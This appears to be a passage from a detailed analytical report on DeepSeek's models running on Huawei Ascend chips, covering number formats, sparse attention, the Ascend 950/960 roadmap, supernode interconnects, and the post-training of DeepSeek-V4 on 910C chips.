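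The link between the failed run and R2's delay is weaker still. One person told Olcott and Wu that the problems with Ascend were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May, while another said labelling the training data had also taken longer than expected. In June, TechNode (2025) had relayed a different explanation, reported by The Information, that a shortage of Nvidia's H20 was holding the model back and that Liang was dissatisfied with its performance. These accounts can all be true, because a team that loses months on one kind of chip would be hurt more by a shortage of the other.

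Ritwik Gupta, a UC Berkeley researcher who follows Huawei's AI work, told the Financial Times that training leading models on Huawei's chips was "a matter of time". DeepSeek did not release a model called R2 in 2025, and it reportedly now plans to train V5 on Ascend in 2027.

### The UE8M0 scaling format

On 21 August 2025, a week after the Financial Times report, DeepSeek released V3.1 and announced that the model used a scaling format called UE8M0. In a comment under its post, DeepSeek said the format was "designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips", according to Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*. More than 2,800 Chinese stocks rose afterwards.

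UE8M0 is a format for the scaling factor that a group of FP8 numbers shares. The name stands for unsigned, eight exponent bits and no mantissa bits (the bits that hold a number's digits), so every factor is a power of two. The eight bits store a whole number from 0 to 254, and subtracting 127 from it gives the exponent. A stored 127 therefore means a factor of 1, 128 means 2 and 129 means 4.

In the last section's example, a group whose largest entry was 4,480 needed a factor of 10 to fit into FP8. UE8M0 cannot store 10. A factor of 8 is too small, since it leaves 560, above FP8's limit of 448, so the software has to use 16, which it stores as 131. The entry becomes 280, FP8 rounds that to 288, and multiplying by 16 gives 4,608, nearly 3% too much. A factor of 10 would have reproduced this entry exactly, but only because 4,480 divided by 10 is 448, a number FP8 can store. For most entries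 the two factors are about equally accurate, though very small entries tend to be less accurate with the larger one. For example, 0.05 becomes about 0.059 with a factor of 10 and 0.0625 with 16.

In return, the hardware becomes simpler. To multiply by 16, a chip adds 4 to the number's exponent and leaves the digits unchanged, so it needs no multiplier for the scaling and makes no new rounding error. The factor also takes up one byte, compared with four for an FP32 factor. This reduces the extra storage from 3.1% to 0.8% for groups of 128 FP8 numbers and from 12.5% to 3.1% for groups of 32, which makes small groups more practical.

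Many observers took the comment as a sign that DeepSeek was coordinating with chipmakers. Huawei's 910C had no FP8 units, yet DeepSeek knew, or believed it knew, which format an unreleased chip would handle well. Cao's South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek’s V3.1 model emerges as ‘key pillar’ for China’s chip self-sufficiency* quoted analysts at Cinda Securities as saying that China's AI development was entering a stage of "software-hardware collaboration".

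The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek did not name a chip or a manufacturer, as the Hangzhou government's *China's DeepSeek drops upgraded V3.1 model optimized for Chinese-made chips* (2025) noted, and Huawei is only one of several Chinese companies that make AI chips. In 2023 a group of companies including Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft had already published a standard with the same kind of power-of-two factors, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips support. Any chipmaker following that standard would have arrived at the format without DeepSeek's help. According to Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025), markets had misunderstood the comment, and the title suggests that DeepSeek was prodding chipmakers to adopt FP8. Even if DeepSeek knew the specifications of an unreleased chip, it may only have fitted its model to them, as it had with the H800. In September Huawei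 announced that the Ascend 950 would support FP8.

### V3.2-Exp on Ascend at release

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model, on 29 September 2025, and it ran on Ascend the same day. Earlier models ran on Ascend only after Huawei or others had adapted them. V3.2-Exp was harder to adapt than a routine update because it introduced a new kind of attention.

In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one. V3.2-Exp first scores each earlier token for relevance, using a small component called the lightning indexer, and then runs full attention only on the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is 1.6% of the total. The indexer still processes every earlier token, but it does far less arithmetic for each than full attention does. To isolate the effect of this change, DeepSeek trained the model in the same way as its predecessor,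 and found little difference in quality. The score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, stayed at 85.0, while the score on one mathematics competition fell from 86.1 to 83.6.

No existing kernel did this, so every make of chip needed new ones. DeepSeek published fast versions for Nvidia's chips. For Ascend, Huawei's engineers and volunteers on vLLM, another open-source program for serving models, prepared custom kernels that users had to install separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*. DeepSeek had also written the indexer for FP8, which Ascend chips of the time lacked. The instructions in LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) therefore use INT8 parameters on Ascend, along with separate attention software. This first version for Ascend worked, but the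 instructions switch off the reuse of earlier prompts, one of the features that had made CloudMatrix384 efficient. The instructions for Nvidia's chips leave it on.

The hardware needed depended on the number format. The parameters take up about 670 gigabytes in 8-bit format, and vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists one server with 16 dies of 64 gigabytes each, equivalent to eight 910Cs. Ascend-SACT's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, a guide for the older 910B, uses BF16, which doubles the model's size, and specifies at least 32 chips in two servers. Users also have to compile the custom kernels for their exact chip, turn off a software version check, and confirm that five tests pass.

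Such tests matter because a rewritten kernel can run without errors and still give slightly wrong answers. CANN's *NPU TileLang 使用指南*, a guide to writing Ascend kernels in the open-source language TileLang, includes a test that compares the new attention's results with those of a simple, slow calculation and accepts differences of about 1%. In November, DeepSeek corrected an error in its own demonstration code. The indexer had arranged information about the tokens' positions in the wrong order, which may have made the model's answers worse.

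Tom's Hardware concluded that the same model could move between Nvidia's and Chinese chips with minimal changes. That is fair for customers who install the finished software, but someone had to write and test the kernels first. The kernels were ready on release day, so Huawei almost certainly saw the new design in advance. Cambricon and Hygon, two other Chinese chipmakers, also announced support that day, so Huawei was not the only company DeepSeek was working with. DeepSeek gave Chinese chipmakers early access to V4 before its April 2026 release but withheld it from Nvidia and AMD, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*.

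## Huawei's Ascend 950 and 960 chips, September 2025 to September 2026

Huawei's engineers were still fitting DeepSeek's models to the 910C when the company announced the chips that would replace it, on 18 September 2025 at Huawei Connect, its annual conference in Shanghai. In his keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, scheduled the Ascend 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT for the fourth, the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 for the fourth quarter of 2028. The 960 and 970 would each double the computing speed of the previous generation. Xu also repeated an admission from the previous year that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time. Huawei planned to compensate by joining more chips into one machine.

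### The revised roadmap

On 17 September 2026 David Wang, another rotating chairman, brought part of the schedule forward. According to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of his keynote, the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. The 970 is still due in 2028, and a new chip, the 980, is due in 2029. *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives the same dates for the two 960s.

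The two chips' dates moved by different amounts because they started from the same date. 董 (2026) points out in *华为全联接大会* that the 2025 roadmap gave only one date for the whole 960 series. Some headlines reported the three-quarter change as "nine months", which is a fair approximation. Since Huawei named only quarters, the real change could be from about six months to almost a year.

The release dates for the large machines built from the 960 moved much less. 董 reports that the air-cooled version of the 960 supernode will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version in the fourth, the original date for the whole system. A customer who wants a full supernode will therefore get it at most one quarter earlier than first planned. The 950DT has also only just arrived. In a summary of a press session held on the day of Wang's keynote, Huawei (2026) quotes Xu as saying that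 large-scale supply of 950DT systems would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If Huawei keeps to its dates, the 960DT will follow within months.

### What is new in the chips

The 950 removes several limits that made the 910C awkward for DeepSeek's models. It calculates in FP8, MXFP8 and MXFP4. The last two use power-of-two scaling factors, like those DeepSeek announced with V3.1. The 950 can fetch as little as 128 bytes from memory at a time, down from 512, so a program that needs scattered 128-byte pieces no longer has to read four times as much data as it uses. This should help with attention like V3.2-Exp's, which picks out tokens from all over a long text.

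Earlier Ascend chips mainly applied one instruction to a whole block of numbers at a time. The 950 can also run many small threads that each work on their own data. Nvidia's CUDA works the same way, so this should make Ascend easier to program for people who know Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI's computing needs, notes that Huawei gave up chip area for this feature even while making the dies smaller.

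Some of these changes match what DeepSeek had asked chipmakers for. Xu said that customers and partners had made many requests for Ascend, but did not say that DeepSeek had shaped the 950. The design of a chip due in early 2026 was probably well advanced when DeepSeek published its first list of requests in December 2024.

The table compares the chips, with computing speed in PFLOPS (1,000 trillion operations a second) and interconnect bandwidth counted in both directions.

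| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 960DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | none | 2 | 2 | 4 | 13.5 |
| FP8 | none | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 16-bit | 0.78 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 1 | 2.25 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Interconnect | 0.78 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
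| Date | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q4 2026 | Q1 2027 | second half of 2025 |

The 910C's memory and interconnect figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and its computing speed comes from dividing Xu's total of 300 PFLOPS by 384 chips. The 16-bit figures for the 950s come from a Huawei product page, and the 960DT's figure assumes twice the 950's speed, as Xu promised. By these figures, the 950 is slower than the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek would probably have had to use for its training attempt in 2025, and is faster only when using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

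ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT has 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s, 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950 generation. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* had listed both figures for the 960 a year earlier, and Xu's plan for a supernode of 15,488 chips with 4,460 TB of memory also works out to 288 GB per chip. Huawei seems to have changed the release date without changing these specifications.

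The finished product may fall short of it, because the 950s on sale are weaker than the ones Xu announced. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) describes a card with one 950PR that reaches 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 and has at most 112 GB of memory. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists a cabinet of 64 950DTs with 58.8 PFLOPS in FP8, or 0.92 per chip, and 96 GB each instead of 144. Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* lists eight 950DTs with a total of 6.43 PFLOPS, or 0.8 each. The 950DT still has the promised memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s. Chipmakers often sell chips with faulty parts switched off, which could explain the lower speeds, and a memory shortage could explain the 96 GB.

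### Why there are PR and DT versions

The 950PR and 950DT contain the same processor but different memory. PR stands for prefill and recommendation (choosing which products or videos to show a user), and DT stands for decode and training. Xu argued that prefill and recommendation need a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth, so customers could save money with the PR version's cheaper memory, HiBL 1.0. The DT version uses a faster type, HiZQ 2.0.

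In the first section's example, a model with 100 billion parameters in FP8, the arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt takes 400 milliseconds on either chip. Reading the parameters takes 25 milliseconds on the 950DT and 62.5 on the 950PR, so the 950PR's slower memory adds almost no time. In decode for a single user, where the time depends mainly on reading the parameters, the 950PR would take two and a half times as long as the 950DT.

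Epoch AI suggests another reason for the split, that Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory for all its chips. Huawei calls HiBL 1.0 a form of high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the slower and more plentiful kind found in phones. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory modules are too far from the processor to be ordinary high-bandwidth memory. The 950PR also has only half the bandwidth of the older 910C, which would be strange if Huawei had a free choice of memory. Both reasons can be true, since a company short of fast memory would save it for the jobs that need it most.

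The release order fits this explanation. The 950PR came first, when Chinese factories made very little high-bandwidth memory, and the 950DT followed as output grew. Huawei has reversed the order for the 960. It may expect to have enough high-bandwidth memory by early 2027, or it may want a better training chip sooner.

### Decode on the 960DT

Decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Based on the table, a 960DT would generate text about 2.4 times as fast as a 950DT when running the same model for the same number of users. The 960DT also has twice the memory, so it can serve more users at once. The next table shows the effect of this for the same 100-billion-parameter model, with one gigabyte of memory for each user's conversation.

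| | 950DT, 144 GB | 960DT, same number of users | 960DT, memory full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 44 | 44 | 188 |
| Data read per step | 144 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Time per token for each user | 36 ms | 15 ms | 30 ms |
| Tokens per second, all users | 1,222 | 2,933 | 6,267 |

With its memory full, the 960DT produces tokens about five times as fast as the 950DT. The parameters take up 100 gigabytes on either chip, so doubling the memory more than quadruples the space for conversations. On the 960DT, the arithmetic for each step would take 19 milliseconds, less than the 30 needed to read the memory.

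A fivefold gain per chip is close to the best case. When an operator spreads a model over many chips, the parameters occupy only a small part of each chip's memory, and the gain falls towards 2.4 times. The interconnect could reduce it further for mixture-of-experts models that already spend much of their time sending tokens between chips. Xu promised twice as many interconnect ports on the 960, but his figures for the whole supernode come to 2.2 TB/s per chip, only 10% more than on the 950.

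### How far behind Nvidia the chips are

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 has roughly seven times the raw computing performance of an Ascend 950. The original calculation uses the chips' theoretical maximums at FP4, dividing the B300's 13.5 PFLOPS by the 950's 2 PFLOPS to get 6.75. The ratio varies greatly by measure, as the next table shows. Each entry is the B300's figure divided by the Ascend chip's.

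| Measure | 950PR | 950DT | 960DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 3.4 |
| FP8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Memory bandwidth | 5 | 2 | 0.83 |

The gap is widest in FP4 because Nvidia built the B300 to run FP4 three times as fast as FP8, while the 950 runs it twice as fast. For a developer who trains in FP8, as DeepSeek did with V3, the factor of 4.5 is more useful. For decode, a factor of 2 is a better estimate, and by that measure the 960DT would be ahead of the B300.

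The comparison is somewhat worse for Huawei when it uses the chips the company actually sells. The 950DTs in the Atlas 950 cabinet reach 1.78 PFLOPS each in FP4, so the B300 is 7.6 times as fast. Epoch AI expects a wider gap in real use, because Nvidia's more mature software keeps more of the chip busy. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 about $40,000, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much FP4 performance per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

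Epoch AI projected that the FP4 gap between Nvidia and Huawei chips would reach about 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation. That ratio is consistent with comparing a Rubin chip of about 35 PFLOPS with the 950, and Epoch AI's schedule still had Huawei's 960 supernode arriving in late 2027. If Huawei meets the new date and delivers the 960DT early in 2027, the ratio is closer to 9, which is still larger than today's gap. Epoch AI expects the 970, in late 2028, to be the first Ascend chip to come near Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024.

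### Supernodes and UnifiedBus

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The supernode of 384 910Cs was its first large product of this kind, and Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these supernodes by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can hold up to 8,192 950DTs. At full size it would fill 160 cabinets and deliver 16 exaFLOPS (16,000 PFLOPS) in FP4.

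Xu said this would be 6.7 times the computing power of NVL144, the system Nvidia planned for late 2026. His figure probably refers to FP8, because the ratio is lower in FP4. Peddie, in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super*, puts five NVL144 racks at 18 exaFLOPS in FP4, or 3.6 each, which makes Huawei's system only 4.4 times as powerful as one rack in that format. Xu was also comparing 160 Huawei cabinets with a single Nvidia rack, and five of those racks would outperform the whole Huawei system in FP4.

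The machines on sale are smaller than planned. Huawei's product page lists the Atlas 950 with up to 1,024 chips, and Huawei exhibited one of that size in July 2026. The planned size of the 960 supernode has fallen from 15,488 chips in Xu's roadmap to 4,096 in Wang's. The smaller version would match the 8 exaFLOPS in FP8 that Xu had promised for 8,192 950DTs. It is unclear how widely customers use the 950 machines. Wang described 950 supernodes as in commercial use at scale, while Xu said on the same day that those with the 950DT were still under test. Wang may have meant systems with the 950PR. 董 attributes the 1,000 deployed supernodes to the 950, but TechNode and 杨 both attribute them to the 910C, which is much more plausible because the 950 machines had just entered service.

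A supernode's size matters because training large models takes a lot of memory. In the same press session, Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, said six or seven Chinese developers would aim to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years. At 16 bytes per parameter, the largest would need 640 TB, which would fit in the 8,192-chip machine's 1,152 TB. The 1,024-chip version has about 98 TB, enough for around 6 trillion parameters, so developers using it would have to split the training of these models across several supernodes.

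Large supernodes should also waste less time. Wang said that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters made of ordinary servers. In a Huawei simulation of 100,000 chips, grouping them into supernodes of about 4,000 instead of servers of eight raised utilisation by a factor of 2.75. Removing a 40% communication share entirely would raise it by a factor of at most 1.67, so either the simulated chips had been waiting at least 64% of the time or supernodes also save time in some other way. No real training run has yet confirmed the gain.

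The connections inside a supernode use UnifiedBus. Xu said research on it began in 2019, and Huawei published the UnifiedBus 2.0 specifications in September 2025 so that other companies could build compatible parts. Any processor can read another's memory directly, and Xu put the delay between chips in different cabinets at 2.1 microseconds.

The connections between chips in a supernode are not all equally good. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, all the chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time, though the speed drops to about a ninth once data leaves the rack. Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips. Epoch AI explains that Huawei connects 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group and eight groups in a supernode, and that traffic between distant chips has to share links that may be congested. The 2 TB/s in the table is the total a chip can send to and receive from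 the network, so that speed isn't guaranteed between distant chips. The severity of this problem matters for DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models, but Huawei has not published the figure that would show it, the bandwidth between the two halves of a supernode.

### Peerium

Huawei announced a broader design, the Peerium Computing Architecture, on the day of Wang's keynote. Huawei says it can make a million processors work as one computer. In an ordinary server, a general-purpose processor directs the accelerators and often handles their data. In Peerium, accelerators, general-purpose processors, memory and storage connect to UnifiedBus as peers and can exchange data directly.

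*Many Processors, Still One Computer* (2026) describes the programming method behind it, called Nested BSP. Bulk synchronous parallel (BSP) is an established way to divide parallel work into steps. In each step, all processors calculate, exchange results and wait for the others to finish. With a million processors, all of them would have to wait for the slowest at every step. Nested BSP puts smaller steps inside larger ones. For example, the 64 chips in one cabinet could complete ten rounds among themselves before the cabinet exchanges results with the others. Most traffic then stays on the short, fast links.

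Developers of large models already arrange their training roughly this way, with the heaviest communication inside a server and lighter communication between servers. Huawei adds one set of commands and memory addresses for the whole machine, which could save programmers a lot of work but doesn't remove the congestion between distant chips. A million is the design's limit, and the largest system Huawei has described as under deployment is a cluster of 256,000 cards from the 950 generation.

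### Optical parts, failures and power

Connecting so many cabinets requires optical fibre, because copper cables, though fast, can join two cabinets at most, according to Xu. Each end of a fibre needs a module that turns electrical signals into light and back, and these modules use power and break down. A supernode of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips would need 48,000 modules, nearly 12 per chip. Even if modules lasted 100 years on average, more than one would fail each day.

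For the 960, Huawei has developed Hi-ONE, which replaces ordinary optical modules and uses near-packaged optics. It places the part that produces the light next to the chip, so the electrical signal travels a shorter distance and loses less energy. Each Hi-ONE carries 7.2 terabits a second, as much as nine ordinary modules, and 5,500 of them replace all 48,000 modules. 杨 reports that this saves more than 550 kilowatts per supernode, or about 134 watts per chip, and doubles the time the system runs without a fault. But a broken Hi-ONE interrupts nine times as much traffic as a broken module. Huawei's interconnect can detect a fault in an optical path and switch to another within about 100 nanoseconds, which should hide many such failures from the software.

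Wang put the availability of the 960 supernode at 99.8%, so it would be out of service for about 17 hours a year. That is good for a single machine, but a training run on 100,000 chips would need about 25 supernodes. If they fail independently, at least one would be down about 5% of the time, and the run would stop unless it had spare chips or could continue with fewer.

The most obvious drawback of using more chips is higher power use. The 384-chip 910C machine used about four times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 system, according to *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* in Tom's Hardware. A cabinet of 64 950DTs draws about 100 kilowatts, so a cluster of 256,000 chips would need around 400 megawatts for its computing cabinets alone. Liao said the power supply at a single data-centre site in China was one reason for choosing a cluster of roughly this size.

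## DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend chips, April to June 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026, just after the Ascend 950PR came out. Huawei announced support for V4 within hours. Six weeks later, the Shenzhen government said that a team including Huawei had further trained the larger version of V4 on about 1,000 of the older Ascend 910C chips. DeepSeek itself had reportedly failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips the year before.

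### The model

V4 comes in two sizes, both mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*. Both can handle texts of up to a million tokens. The final version of V4-Pro came out on 13 August, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

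Ordinary attention would require far too much computing power at that length, so V4 shortens its record of earlier tokens. About half of V4-Pro's layers merge every four tokens into one entry, which gives 250,000 entries for a million-token text. An indexer like the one in V3.2-Exp then selects the 1,024 most relevant. The remaining layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries, roughly 7,800 for a text of the same length. Every layer also uses the latest 128 tokens unmerged, because recent words usually matter most.

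An entry consists of 512 numbers, which serve as both key and value. V4 stores 448 of them in FP8 and the 64 that encode position in 16 bits each, so an entry takes up 576 bytes. Each entry covers four tokens, which works out to 144 bytes per token, and the indexer adds 16. V4-Pro has about 30 layers that work this way, and the layers with heavier merging add very little, so the total is about 5 KB per token. V3 needed 70 KB per token, so a million-token conversation now takes up about 5 GB instead of 70 GB. DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of the memory V3.2 needs for this record and 27% of the arithmetic per token.

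V4 stores its routed experts, which hold nearly all of its parameters, in FP4. This shrinks V4-Pro from about 1.6 TB in FP8 to roughly 0.9 TB. To limit the loss of quality, DeepSeek rounded these parameters to FP4 during post-training so that the model could adapt to the rounding. It then converted them to FP8 for the calculations. FP8 could hold the rounded values exactly, so DeepSeek's existing FP8 training software worked without changes.

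### The chips it ran on

Huawei said in a livestream on release day that the 950PR and 950DT had "day zero" adaptation to V4, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. Huawei did not plan to sell the 950DT until the end of the year, so it had presumably prepared that chip's software on test hardware. Aesop Academy (2026), a weaker source, adds Huawei's A2 and A3 machines, which use the 910B and 910C, to the list of adapted hardware and reports that both sizes of V4 ran on all of it. The claim about the 910C is credible because the Shenzhen team trained both sizes on it soon afterwards.

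Aesop Academy also reports that the two companies designed the integration together instead of adapting V4 to Ascend afterwards. DeepSeek's technical report supports only the narrower claim that DeepSeek tested its software for exchanging tokens between experts on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The software made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with good conventional software. The report does not give separate figures for the two makes of chip, and the code DeepSeek published is for CUDA.

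V4 also ran on Nvidia's chips from the start. NVIDIA (2026) lists V4-Pro as available on its own platform from 23 April, the release date in the United States. DeepSeek almost certainly pre-trained V4 on Nvidia's chips, although it has not named the chips it used. The technical report mentions a "GPU cluster", and it uses "GPU" for Nvidia's chips and "NPU" for Huawei's. The training software also relied on FP8, which no Ascend chip supported before the 950PR.

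Chow and Chen report that DeepSeek warned V4's inference throughput would be limited until Huawei's 950PR supernodes "ship at scale" in the second half of the year. The software already worked, so the main obstacle was the supply of chips.

### Which design choices suit Ascend

V4's shorter record of earlier tokens helps on any chip, but it should help Huawei most, since it is short of fast memory. FP4 helps only on newer chips, and both the 950 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support MXFP4, the version V4 uses. Eight 950PRs with 112 GB each can just hold V4-Pro's parameters. The 910C supports neither FP4 nor FP8, so an operator would need at least 13 of them with 8-bit parameters or 25 with 16-bit ones, even though each 910C has more memory than a 950PR.

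FP4 could also speed up the arithmetic, but DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply FP4 numbers by FP8 numbers no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers. A future chip could in theory do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. A chip designer might make this kind of change to suit a particular developer's models.

V4 also needs less interconnect bandwidth. DeepSeek divided each layer's experts into small groups. While a chip calculates with one group, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. The transfers add no time as long as they finish before the calculations do. In V4-Pro, processing one token in one expert takes 6 × 7,168 × 3,072 operations, about 132 million. Sending the token to the expert takes 7,168 bytes, and returning the result takes 14,336. That is 6,144 operations per byte, so each gigabyte per second of bandwidth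 is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations a second.

The table applies this rule to the chips' theoretical 8-bit speeds, with bandwidth counted in one direction.

| Chip | Speed in PFLOPS | Bandwidth needed | Bandwidth available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800, between servers | almost 2 | 320 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 1.5 | 240 GB/s | 390 GB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 160 GB/s | 1,000 GB/s |
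| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 | 730 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

On paper, V4 suits supernodes much better than the H800 servers DeepSeek used for V3, which helps explain why DeepSeek could drop V3's limit on how many servers a token may visit. The 910C's margin may not exist in practice, though. In Huawei's earlier tests on CloudMatrix384, each chip sent tokens to experts at only about 108 gigabytes a second in a group of 256 dies. But the calculating units also run below their theoretical speed, so the transfers may still keep up.

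The 950DT has six times the bandwidth that V4's expert traffic requires. DeepSeek advises chip designers to aim for the bandwidth required, because adding more takes up chip area and brings little benefit. Huawei has instead made bandwidth one of Ascend's main strengths. That may still be the right choice, because training produces other traffic between chips.

DeepSeek also asked hardware vendors for chips with enough spare power to calculate, read memory and send data at full speed simultaneously. Its software now does all three at once, and chips slow down when they reach their power limit. It also asked for faster signals between chips, so that a chip could send data directly instead of waiting for the receiver to fetch it. For the model itself, DeepSeek proposed simplifying the activation function, a step inside each expert, to avoid exponentials and division.

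Other parts of V4 suit Ascend poorly. Its attention mechanism collects entries from all over a long text, which leaves the matrix units idle until the data arrives. V4 also widens the path that carries information from layer to layer, which requires many small operations and more memory in training. Both features caused problems in the Shenzhen test.

### The post-training test in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen government announced the test in a social media post on 5 June. Feng reported that the team had used at least 1,000 910Cs and carried out "full-parameter" post-training, meaning it adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters. Other methods use less computing power by adjusting only a small part of a model. The participants were Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. DeepSeek was not among them,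 and the team could obtain the model without its help because V4's parameters are public.

Some coverage overstated Huawei's role or the result. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) said that Huawei led the team, but the government described a joint project. Coinlive reported that the team had completed "the training" of V4-Pro, which could suggest that the team had trained the model from scratch.

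As Feng reported it, the announcement gave no running time, amount of data, speed or test scores. Some of these appeared in July in *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the institute's AI training platform team, which Coinlive had named as a participant. The paper almost certainly describes the same project, but it gives no chip count or running time for its V4-Pro results. It also counts each 64 GB processor separately, and a complete 910C contains two. If the government counted the same way, the cluster had only about 500 complete chips.

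The team trained V4 for operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. The model had to read a description of a business problem and write a program to solve it. The team continued V4's pre-training on a mix of specialist and general texts, then fine-tuned it on worked examples. V4-Pro's average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The largest gain, from 43.9% to 61.9%, was on a test of whether the model had set up the problem with the right structure. Its results on general tests mostly held steady or improved, so the chips had evidently calculated useful changes to the parameters.

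### What slowed the 910C down

With the publicly available training software, utilisation on V4-Pro was only 11.67%. Communication took up 52% of the processors' working time, according to *SLAI T-Rex*. Traffic to and from experts, DeepSeek's main communication load on the H800, made up less than 15% of communication time. Most of the rest came from combining results across processors that shared a layer or trained on different data, and from passing results between groups of layers. The team therefore rejected a version of DualPipe, DeepSeek's scheduling method, which overlaps expert traffic with computation but uses more memory. Training already used up to 55 of each processor's 64 GB.

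The team instead split the attention layers across fewer processors, which reduced the need to combine results. It also kept the optimiser's running totals in the servers' ordinary memory and loaded them in pieces, fetching the next piece while the processor worked on the current one.

The slowest kernel was the backward pass of V4's attention, which took 17% of the calculation time. It handled one token at a time and fetched the entries selected for that token from memory, although neighbouring tokens used almost the same entries. The team used an AI agent, AuraKernel, to rewrite such kernels, check that the results were still correct, and time them on real chips. The new version handled several tokens together, which made it up to 1.24 times as fast. Each training step also launched more than 200,000 kernels, many of which only moved data or converted number formats. The team merged many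 of these kernels, and one group became almost nine times as fast.

Together, the changes raised utilisation to 34.22%, nearly three times the starting figure. Part of the 910C's weakness in training therefore came from software that others can also improve. But the work was specific to V4, and developers would have to redo some of it for a model with a different kind of attention.

### Compared with pre-training

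The test involved much more than inference. At 16 bytes per parameter, training V4-Pro takes about 26 TB of memory, which requires at least 200 complete 910Cs if all of it stays on the chips. The test also required backward kernels and an exchange of updates at every step.

It was still tiny compared with pre-training. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training V4-Pro took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. According to the paper, V4-Flash's fine-tuning run had 220 steps of 128 texts, each with up to 8,192 tokens, or at most 231 million tokens in total. The table assumes that V4-Pro's run was the same length and that the continued pre-training used 10 billion tokens, which is probably too high, since the team had only about 100,000 specialist documents. The times are for 1,000 complete 910Cs at the team's best utilisation.

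| | Fine-tuning | Continued pre-training | Original pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.23 billion | 10 billion | 33,000 billion |
| Operations | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10²¹ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Time on 1,000 910Cs | 4 minutes | 3 hours | 14 months |

The real runs took longer, because these times leave out loading, saving and testing the model. DeepSeek would have needed about 4,600 910Cs to finish the original pre-training in three months. None of these figures allows for breakdowns. At the utilisation the team started with, 1,000 chips would have taken more than three years.

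A short run is also weak evidence of reliability. The paper's main evidence of stability is an 800-step run of the smaller V4-Flash on 128 processors, or 64 complete chips, which finished without skipping a step or producing an invalid number. That is encouraging, but pre-training would take thousands of chips and several months.

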